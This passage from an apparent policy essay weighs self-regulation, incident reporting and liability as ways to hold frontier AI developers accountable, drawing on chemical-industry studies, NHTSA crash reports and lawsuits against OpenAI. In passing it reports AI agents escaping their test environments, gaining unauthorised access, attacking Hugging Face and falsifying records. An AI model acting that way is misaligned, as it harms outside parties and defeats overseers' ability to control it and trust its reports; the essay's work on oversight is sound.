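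The programme resembled the voluntary commitments of AI developers. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, in a report that its chief executive signed. Before 2002, no outsider had to certify the results. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently broke the codes, but it had not done so by the time King and Lenox published the first large study of the programme's effect on pollution, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

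Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published two later studies in 2013, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* and *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. Both used more years of data and tried harder to separate the programme's effect from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't.

| Study | Sample | Outcome | Estimated effect of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
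| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, about 1,500 firms, 1987–1996 | Yearly improvement in toxic emissions | Slower improvement, but not statistically significant once each firm or plant has its own baseline |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1,759 firms, 1988–2001 | Emissions weighted by toxicity | 15.9% higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1,867 firms, 1988–2001 | Accidents per 100 plants a year | 2.99 fewer (69.3%), or 0.66 fewer by another method |

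All three had to deal with self-selection. King and Lenox found that companies with higher emissions than others of their size and sector were more likely to join. If members then pollute more than non-members, the programme may not be the cause.

King and Lenox first adjusted for measurable differences such as size and existing emissions, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. When they then gave each firm or plant its own baseline, which removes constant differences between them, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They were more confident that the programme had failed to speed up members' improvement than that it had slowed it. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period, so a simple before-and-after comparison of members would have made the programme look like a success.

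In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft of their pollution study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that comparing each plant with its own baseline is imprecise because few plants changed status during the period. They also distrusted the data on changes in output, because a plant whose production had fallen by 20% might report the ratio of new to old output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

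Their own solution was an instrumental variable, which affects whether a firm joins but does not directly affect the outcome. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might persuade it to join Responsible Care, which would also bring its plant in Louisiana into the programme. That pressure would not directly change pollution in Louisiana, so any difference there should come from membership. The method fails if the company learns from cleaning up one plant how to clean up another.

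By this method, membership raised emissions by 15.9%, enough to cancel nearly four years of the average decline across all the plants. The size of the effect is uncertain. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, also found no reduction, but it found that membership increased air pollution per employee, by 7% to 9%, in only some versions of the calculation.

### Why accidents fell and pollution did not

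The accident study comes closer to a proper test of clustering because it measures exposure. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the same research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, count 304 accidents that caused at least one death or three hospitalisations over 23,780 plant-years. A plant-year is one plant operating for one year.

After the correction for self-selection, membership was associated with fewer accidents, although members' plants had a higher raw rate (1.59 accidents per 100 plant-years, against 1.12 at other plants). This time the instrument was the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required firms to cut these pollutants, so joining a programme that also required cuts cost them little extra. The equipment that removes them does little to prevent falls or explosions.

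Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the different results for accidents and pollution to what each improvement costs and saves a company. A company can prevent some accidents cheaply if its managers pay more attention to safety, and preventing them saves money on liability and insurance. Workers also have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting pollution often means redesigning the production process or buying new equipment, and the company gains little from it if no law restricts the chemical. On this account, a voluntary programme works best where the law already gives firms a reason to improve, so the economists recommend using it to complement regulation.

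The explanation is plausible, but the largest accident estimate is hard to accept at face value. It implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plant-years without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. The study also estimates that accidents related to process safety or the programme's codes fell by 5.75 per 100 plants a year, while all accidents, which include these, fell by an estimated 2.99. Both figures can be right only if other accidents increased. More likely, the estimates are imprecise. In the slides, both effects are significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant.

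The smaller estimate, 0.66 fewer accidents, comes from matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. It implies a fall of about 30%, which is easier to believe, although matching cannot adjust for unrecorded differences. Together, the studies suggest that a voluntary programme without outside checks can reduce some kinds of harm but not others. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a wider literature that is also divided between researchers who find voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and those who find them ineffective or even counterproductive.

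### Leaving a programme

None of these results shows what happens when a firm leaves. If joining Responsible Care prevented accidents, leaving might bring them back, but it need not undo the effects of joining. A company still has its trained workers and rebuilt pressure valves when it resigns, whereas one that drops a team of outside testers immediately loses the main benefit of having them.

King and Lenox also compared each firm with its own baseline. This comparison depends on the firms that joined late or left early, and their performance did not change significantly afterwards. The result combines joining with leaving, and so few firms changed status that it is weak evidence about either.

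*Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016) studied the end of a whole programme, 33/50, run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Almost 1,200 firms agreed, and the agency promised not to penalise any that missed the targets. It closed the programme in 1995.

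Hoang and colleagues followed about 20,000 plants until 2013 and compared participants with non-participants. Participants cut the targeted emissions by as much as 66% during the programme and by a further 20% to 30% after it ended. They also kept adopting more techniques for preventing pollution at its source than non-participants did, though this difference faded over time. A plausible explanation is that companies had already paid for new equipment and procedures and had no reason to remove them.

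This is evidence against the idea that harm always returns when a voluntary programme ends, but the situation differs from a withdrawal gap in two ways. The EPA ended 33/50 on a planned date and declared it a success, whereas a firm that abandons its own safeguard has usually decided that the safeguard costs too much. Federal law also continued to require plants to report their emissions every year, so anyone could still see which companies were polluting after the programme's targets ended.

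Unlike new factory equipment, an AI company's promise to pause has to be kept again with each new model. Better monitoring software or a more secure test environment might outlast the policy that led a company to build it, so the lesson from 33/50 applies better to those safeguards than to a promise to pause.

### What the AI databases count

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. This increase would indicate a higher incident rate only if exposure to AI grew by less than 55% and the database's editors found the same share of incidents in both years.

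The editors review each submission by hand, which makes the records more reliable but slower to appear. Coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. The totals for past years also change as the editors add older incidents.

An editor's choice of research projects can create a cluster of incidents in the database. Atherton, who edits it, reports that it added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 from May to July. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton became interested in manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local news. Those cases account for more than a third of the increase over the previous batch, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to the AI agents that escaped their tests that summer. Atherton warns readers not to treat such concentrations as a measure of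 how often harm occurred.

Most of the entries also have little to do with the safeguards that frontier developers have weakened. Scams and impersonation account for 27 of the 148, and political influence operations for 25. Only 11 concern agents, cybersecurity and related misuse, though that count excludes several agent cases from late July that were held over for the next batch. A test of whether weaker safety frameworks led to more incidents should count only the kinds of incident that the frameworks could have prevented.

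The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger count. It includes "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm, as well as incidents. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it works:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, first from a summary and then from the articles themselves.
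3. Another model writes a description and checks whether the event resembles one already in the monitor.

The running total of incidents and hazards rose from about 17,048 in mid-September to about 19,565 in early December 2026, or by roughly 33 a day. The AI Index reports a monthly peak of 435 for incidents alone, in January 2026.

OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* covers a broad range of events. Its entries dated 1 December 2026 include a central bank's warning about cyber risks and a plan to launch a data centre into orbit, both classed as hazards. One incident combines an AI's break-in to a simulated network in Britain with real attacks on Canadian government services, and a separate entry from the same day appears to cover the same Canadian attacks. The monitor can also list an old event as a new one if articles about it appear more than four days later, so a story that stays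 in the news may be counted several times.

The OECD also replaced its older classification system with language models in November 2024. It has been reclassifying earlier events to make them consistent. Until it finishes, differences between events recorded before and after that date may partly reflect the change of software.

### The missing denominator

The OECD adjusts its incident count for the growth of AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation from January, found that reported incidents were increasing in number but stable relative to all AI-related news events. The monitor's page describes them as falling as a share of AI news. The adjustment helps correct for media attention and weakens any claim that the raw totals prove AI is becoming more dangerous. But the volume of AI news is a poor measure of people's exposure to AI. If a stock market boom doubled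 the number of articles about AI companies, incidents would fall as a share of AI news even though the technology was no safer. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) accordingly treats the data as a record of what the media cover.

A survey for the AI Index has a better denominator, the number of organisations asked. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported at least one AI incident. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey does not show how much AI each organisation used, so this increase could come from greater use of AI.

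Miles driven are an obvious measure of exposure for cars. AI has no single equivalent, because an hour of homework help carries a different risk from an hour of hacking practice by an agent with weak safeguards. Figures on public use would also have left out most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which ran on a model that OpenAI never released. Developers could calculate better measures of exposure from their logs, but they seldom publish figures from them.

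Anthropic's search of its test logs was a rare exception, but it found only three incidents, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 per 100,000 logs. A later search would have to find a very different rate before anyone could be confident that the true rate had changed.

### What a sound test would need

A convincing study of AI incidents would need the following:

- A list of gaps and their dates, drawn up before anyone looks at the incidents, so that quiet gaps count as much as disastrous ones.
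- A fixed definition of a serious incident, limited to harm that the missing safeguard could have affected. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a partial model, which uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's cases by type of risk and severity.
- The date of the conduct as well as the date of disclosure, and enough time for late cases to emerge.
- Exposure figures from each developer, such as agent hours and the number of dangerous tests, from before, during and after the gap.
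- Equal effort to find incidents in every period, for example by searching a random sample of logs in the same way each time.
- Comparison developers with similar models that kept the safeguard.

The study would also need enough incidents. In the earlier example, 3.6 expected incidents gave only a 43% chance of detecting a doubling of the danger. With ten expected incidents, a threshold of 16 would detect a doubling about 84% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 2.4 incidents a year, reaching ten would require a gap of more than four years. Combining three separate 18-month gaps would give 10.8 expected incidents, but only if the developers had recorded exposure the same way during all three.

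## Can interim reporting keep oversight in place?

Compulsory incident reports can keep a regulator informed before safety rules exist, and they give it grounds to punish a company that hides an accident. But they make a product safer only if someone acts on them. The clearest example is from June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered developers of automated driving systems to report their crashes, although no federal safety standard for such systems existed. NHTSA used a power it already had, so the duty began within two weeks. A 2022 law on cyberattacks, by contrast, depended on a new rule, and more than four years later most of the companies it is meant to cover still do not have to report.

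### The order on automated cars

American vehicle law lets NHTSA "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". The agency used this power to issue *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). It served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA already collected some accident data, but its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this was not enough because manufacturers reported only quarterly, could leave out a death unless someone had alleged a defect, and did not identify cars with automated systems.

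The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The table follows the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025.

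| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag going off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | Report | Report | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report | No report | Five days |
| Other damage above $1,000, or less if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |

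A company's deadline runs from the day it learns of an alleged crash, even if it learns from a newspaper or a lawsuit and has not verified the crash. NHTSA publishes the data every month, and companies may ask it to withhold only three items: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

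The first version of NHTSA's Standing General Order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes a 2023 amendment that added a five-day deadline for less serious ones. In 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for the serious crashes to five days too. The one-day deadline had kept company staff on call at weekends, while NHTSA's follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly about the worst crashes.

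In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026), NHTSA kept the order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. It expects 9,574 reports a year, each taking about two hours. The labour cost is roughly $2.4 million a year, or $250 a report, which is very little for an industry of this size.

The order also depends on routine approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which a federal agency needs before it collects information from ten or more companies. Nobody has to answer a request without a valid approval number. NHTSA's three-year approval dated from 6 March 2023. In late May 2026 the agency was asking OMB to reinstate it, which suggests it had expired.

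### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked into its path. The Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it pulled over. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company disclosed it in an update the following month, according to Products Liability Law Reporter.

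By then California had suspended Cruise's licence, as Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* recounts. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Fortune (2024). It also paid three penalties for what it had told the authorities:

- $1.5 million to NHTSA, under a settlement of September 2024. Cruise had to produce a plan for better reporting and meet officials every quarter. It also amended four earlier reports, according to the settlement published by NHTSA.
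- $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record in order to influence its investigation. U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the agreement, under which prosecutors deferred the case.
- $112,500 to California's utilities commission, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

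There was no federal standard for automated driving for Cruise to break, but NHTSA could still punish the company for an incomplete account of the crash. In Bovens's terms, the order made Cruise answer to a forum that could penalise a bad explanation. The federal penalty was small for a subsidiary of General Motors, though, and came almost a year after the crash. California acted within weeks because it could suspend Cruise's licence.

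### What the crash reports leave out

Companies do not have to report how far their cars drive, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates from the reports. When commenters raised this in 2026, NHTSA replied that the order was meant to give early warning of defects and was not designed for comparing companies.

NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates, and it required mileage from Cruise, according to Tesla North's *NHTSA Slaps $1.5 Million Fine on Cruise for Crash Reporting Failure* (2024). Relying on such requests is reasonable for NHTSA but works poorly for everyone else. Reporting mileage routinely would probably add only modest work, since California already collects it from operators, as VDOT, Virginia's transport department, told NHTSA.

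Companies also differ in how reliably they detect crashes. Driverless cars carry many sensors and record crashes in detail, but the maker of an ordinary car with Level 2 assistance may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. A company with better monitoring can therefore look more dangerous. Some companies also wrongly recorded Level 2 systems as automated driving, or the reverse, according to NHTSA's page on the data.

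The order leaves out near misses altogether. NHTSA declined to add them because of the extra work for companies.

### Immunity in exchange for candour

American aviation has a separate scheme for near misses. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

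The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily report anything unsafe to NASA, the space agency, which cannot punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. In return, the Federal Aviation Administration does not fine a pilot or suspend the pilot's licence for a violation if these conditions hold:

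- The pilot sent a report to NASA within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.
- The violation was inadvertent, and involved no crime or accident.
- It did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The agency had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The immunity is narrow because the agency can still record the violation and use evidence from other sources. It gives up the power to impose small penalties on people who might otherwise keep quiet about a mistake. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, far more than any inspector could have discovered, but they can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs because people choose whether to report.

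### A reporting law without its rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. It will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but the duty does not begin until CISA issues a rule specifying who must report and what they must include.

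CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and had until October 2025 to finish it. It postponed publication to May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026*, 2025) and later to September (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). A lapse in the department's funding delayed public meetings on the rule. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, though everyone else can use a voluntary form.

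CISA had a harder job than NHTSA. It had to define a reporting duty in advance for large parts of the economy, and commenters feared that its definition of an incident would flood the agency with trivial reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). NHTSA sent an order to companies it could list by name and corrected the details afterwards. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, so NHTSA's method suits them better.

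### The design choices

| Choice | For the first option | For the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: harm or near misses? | Harm is easier to verify and produces fewer reports | Near misses can give warning before anyone is hurt |
| Deadline: one to three days, or longer? | Evidence is fresh, and other possible victims can protect themselves | Reports are more accurate, and companies need fewer staff on call |
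| Recipient: regulator or neutral body? | A regulator can order changes | People confide more in a body that cannot punish them |
| Publication: with or without names? | Outsiders can compare companies and spot omissions | Companies may disclose more |
| Exposure data: none or some? | Reporting costs less | Researchers can calculate rates |
| Protection: none or limited immunity? | The authorities keep every sanction | Reporters have less reason to hide mistakes |

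A regulator could combine these options by requiring named reports of actual harm and promising confidentiality for near misses. Aviation does roughly this, since airlines must separately notify investigators of accidents.

### Reports from AI developers

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, treats how to triage incident information as one of the early choices that will shape the state's oversight for years. It also concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

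SB 53's threshold was too high to cover the Hugging Face attack, and part of it requires a judgement about whether an event "materially" increases catastrophic risk. NHTSA's triggers are mostly events anyone can observe, such as an air bag deploying or a car being towed. For AI agents, the equivalents might be entering a system the developer does not own, using a stranger's credentials, or switching off a monitor. Company staff could check their logs for each of these without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

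NHTSA's two deadlines also suggest a way to triage reports. A developer could report within five days if an agent affects an outsider or escapes its test environment, and send a monthly count of lesser events along with the number of agent runs. Anthropic found three break-ins when it searched its test logs, few enough to report individually. In the Hugging Face case, at least 96 transcripts contained falsified records, most of them minor on their own, so an official would learn more from a single total than from 96 separate forms.

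The case for including near misses is strong. On 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken over an internal server. A rule that covered only outside harm, as NHTSA's covers only crashes, would not have required a report. A five-day rule that included escapes from control would have required one by 10 July, only a day before the attack. A report on the agents' unauthorised internet access in late May would have given officials much more time.

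California's confidential reports go to legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions, according to CalMatters (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had set out the ideas behind the law. It raised the possibility of a public registry of AI incidents, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. Some delay before publication is sensible if a report describes a flaw that others could exploit. Removing the company's name would achieve less than it does in aviation, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one was involved.

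SB 53 also protects whistleblowers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This is a useful check on omissions like Cruise's, because employees can report what a company left out.

### Powers that already exist

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has the closest American match to NHTSA's power. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file reports and answer questions. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they protect children who use companion chatbots. An order to fewer than ten developers would avoid the OMB approval that NHTSA needs. But the FTC normally uses the power for one-off studies, and a developer could argue in court that continuous reports on escaped agents have too little to do with consumers or competition.

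Other powers have different limits:

- The Defense Production Act supported President Biden's reporting order, and a president could use it again, but the next president could cancel the duty just as easily.
- The government can put reporting duties in its contracts. Rules close to completion in October 2026 would make contractors report breaches of sensitive data within 72 hours, according to Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*. A similar clause for AI would reach only developers that sell to the government.
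- CIRCIA may eventually cover some AI companies, but it requires reports from the victims of cyberattacks. In a case like Hugging Face's, the duty would fall on the company that the agents attacked rather than on their developer.
- New York's financial regulator will be able to write detailed reporting rules under the RAISE Act from January 2027.

A federal order does not have to duplicate the state's work. SB 53 lets California's emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The main obstacle is political, because the Trump administration has the necessary powers but has said that AI companies should police themselves.

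### Will anyone act, and will companies be candid?

Critics of interim reporting can point out that more than five years of crash reports have not led to a federal safety standard. In July 2026 the government was still developing requirements for how automated cars behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A planned rule on assessing the cars' performance would begin with a request for public comment, as its entry on OMB's website shows. Reporting may have made the delay easier to accept, because the regulator could say it was monitoring crashes.

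The reports have still had some effect. NHTSA says those on Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations, and it can order a recall if it finds a defect. California's emergency office has no comparable power over an AI model, so the same reports would achieve less there unless the office passed them to someone who could act.

Fear of lawsuits can also discourage frank reporting, since a report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that liability protection for companies that share information about cyber threats expires on 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it. Their lobbying shows that they value the protection, but not how much information they would withhold without it.

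Making reports compulsory solves only part of this problem, because a company can still omit important facts, as Cruise did when it left the worst fact out of its reports. CIRCIA offers a compromise. Once its rule applies, courts generally may not admit a company's report as evidence, but an injured party can still sue and prove the same facts from other records. A similar rule for AI would protect developers that report candidly without excusing their conduct, although victims would still need to know about an incident before they could sue.

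## Can liability hold firms to account until rules apply?

Liability can hold an AI firm to account before any AI rule applies, because courts can enforce general duties, such as taking reasonable care and not deceiving customers, without a new statute. Ten American states sued OpenAI on such grounds between June and November 2026. Lawsuits work best when a victim can prove the harm and the firm can afford to pay for it, so they are least effective for a rare catastrophe that would cost more than the firm owns.

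A court comes closer to Bovens's idea of a forum than an office that only receives reports does. It can order a firm to hand over documents, hear the firm's staff under oath, and make the firm pay or change its practices. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had none of these powers. The prospect of a lawsuit also gives a firm a reason to be careful in advance.

### Shavell's four tests

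In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell proposed four tests for deciding when society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should rely on rules set beforehand.

| Test | Favours liability | Favours regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | The firm knows more than a regulator | A regulator knows more than the firm |
| Can the firm pay? | Its assets cover the possible harm | The harm could exceed its assets |
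| Will anyone sue? | Victims can tell who harmed them | The harm is widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace |
| What does it cost to run? | Accidents are rare, so courts have few cases | Inspecting firms costs less than litigating |

Frontier developers know more about their models than any official does, which is an argument for liability. An ill-informed regulator may demand the wrong safeguard, while a firm that expects to pay for accidents can choose the right one. But sometimes the firm doesn't know the risk either, as when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests before its leaders had heard about the agents' message board. Private knowledge also makes a firm harder to sue. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during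 testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

The parties harmed may not sue. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff for the July attack, had taken no action by the end of September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI's terms of use send customers' disputes to private arbitration. After a breach at Mixpanel, OpenAI's data analytics provider, customers brought a proposed class action, and OpenAI asked the court to make them arbitrate individually, according to the law blog Alston Privacy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026) reports that the plaintiff dropped the case in May 2026. State attorneys general have not agreed to any such terms, which is one reason their suits matter.

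Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful and careless firms alike. This advantage is small for frontier AI, because a regulator would have only a handful of developers to supervise and several states are now investigating the same events at the same company.

Whether a developer can pay damages depends on the size of the harm. OpenAI could probably compensate a family or a hacked company, but no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Shavell concluded that society often needs both liability and regulation, and that conclusion fits frontier AI well.

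### When the harm is larger than the firm

Suppose a firm's model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected cost to society is 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million. If the firm has only $2 billion in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected cost is 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million. In general, the firm's expected cost is the probability of the accident multiplied by the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets.

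| Safeguard | Cost | Benefit to society | Benefit to the firm | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the risk | $50 million | $100 million | $20 million | No |
| Removes the risk | $15 million | $100 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Cuts the harm from $10 billion to $3 billion | $15 million | $70 million | $0 | No |

The firm would need at least $5 billion in assets before the $50 million safeguard was worth buying. The last row is the most troubling because reducing the harm to $3 billion saves society a great deal but gains the firm nothing, since it goes bankrupt either way. Although liability gives a small firm some reason to prevent a catastrophe, it may therefore give the firm no reason to reduce the damage from one.

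The largest developers have more to lose. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion, so the company could probably raise $10 billion. But a disaster serious enough to produce an enormous claim would also frighten investors, making that money harder to raise. Smaller companies that build on someone else's model, or release their own for anyone to download, would be even less able to pay such a claim.

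One remedy, which the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024, is for courts to award punitive damages when an AI system causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. In the example, the firm's expected liability is $80 million too low. If the same carelessness also has a 20% chance of causing a minor accident, an extra award of $400 million for that accident would make up the difference (0.20 × $400 million). The firm could afford to pay it. But a judge would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been, and American courts limit how far punitive damages can exceed the actual harm.

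### The nuclear precedent

In 1957, private companies hesitated to build nuclear power stations because a single accident could ruin them, and insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators of large reactors to buy that cover, added government money above it, and capped the industry's total liability for an accident. From 1975, Congress gradually replaced the government's share with a pool that the operators fund.

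| | 1957 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance the operator must buy | $60 million | $500 million per site |
| Next layer | Up to $500 million from the government | Up to about $166 million per reactor, from every operator |
| Cap on total liability | $560 million | About $16 billion |

Operators pay into the pool only after an accident that exhausts the first layer. For the most serious accidents, they must give up several legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million, well within the first layer.

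Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators pay nothing to insure against harm above it. Such harm is possible, since Japan's government has estimated the total cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including work at the plant, at more than ¥20 trillion, several times the American cap. Defenders reply that an operator without a cap would go bankrupt, and that victims do better with a guaranteed $16 billion than with an unlimited claim against a company that cannot pay. Congress has also promised to consider further compensation if the money runs out.

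Economists disagree about how large the subsidy is. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it in 1990 at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules of the time, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. The estimates differ because they depend on the chance of a disaster that has never happened in the United States. Critics are right that the cap is a subsidy, since without it an operator would have to risk any assets it has beyond its share of the pool, but the insurance and the pool have also made compensation more certain, as defenders say. Congress could give people harmed by AI the same certainty without capping liability.

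A pool compensates victims better than it motivates firms to prevent accidents. Five AI developers might each have $2 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. If all five promise to contribute $2 billion after any accident, the victims of the first one receive everything they are owed. Each firm's expected bill rises to about $100 million, but $80 million of that is for accidents at the other four. A safeguard that eliminated a firm's own risk would still save it only $20 million. The members therefore have to inspect one another or charge riskier firms more. American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect each other's plants after Three Mile Island, but they already had a federal regulator that could shut a reactor down.

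Congress also meant Price-Anderson to be temporary. It set a ten-year term, expecting insurers to learn enough about reactors to offer more cover. It has renewed the scheme repeatedly, most recently in 2024, and the current term ends in 2065.

### The cases against OpenAI

| Who sued | Date in 2026 | Legal theory | Remedy sought | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, public nuisance | Court orders to end the practices and the nuisance; personal liability for chief executive Sam Altman | Request for a temporary injunction, 28 September |
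| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit | 29 September | Unfair competition, through a breach of California's computer crime law | Ban on unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents; no damages | Complaint filed |
| Eight states | 14 October | Breach of state consumer protection laws | Relief under those laws | Eight complaints filed |
| California | 16 November | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices, repayment of money, civil penalties | Complaint filed |

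California's suit is the most direct test of whether older law can fill a coverage gap. A state official had concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but Bonta could still demand documents and sue within four months of learning of OpenAI's part in it. Both of his claims rest on general laws. He argues that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control when it did not. He also argues that testing dangerous models without proper safeguards is a public nuisance, a label courts have traditionally applied to problems like polluted rivers and blocked roads.

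Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once, a defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled customers, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. A court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices may matter more than either sum.

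OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards, and said it would continue to work with Bonta's office. Other developers' similar problems are a poor legal defence, but they expose a weakness of liability as a substitute for regulation. A court order binds only the defendant, so OpenAI might have to pay for precautions that its rivals could skip.

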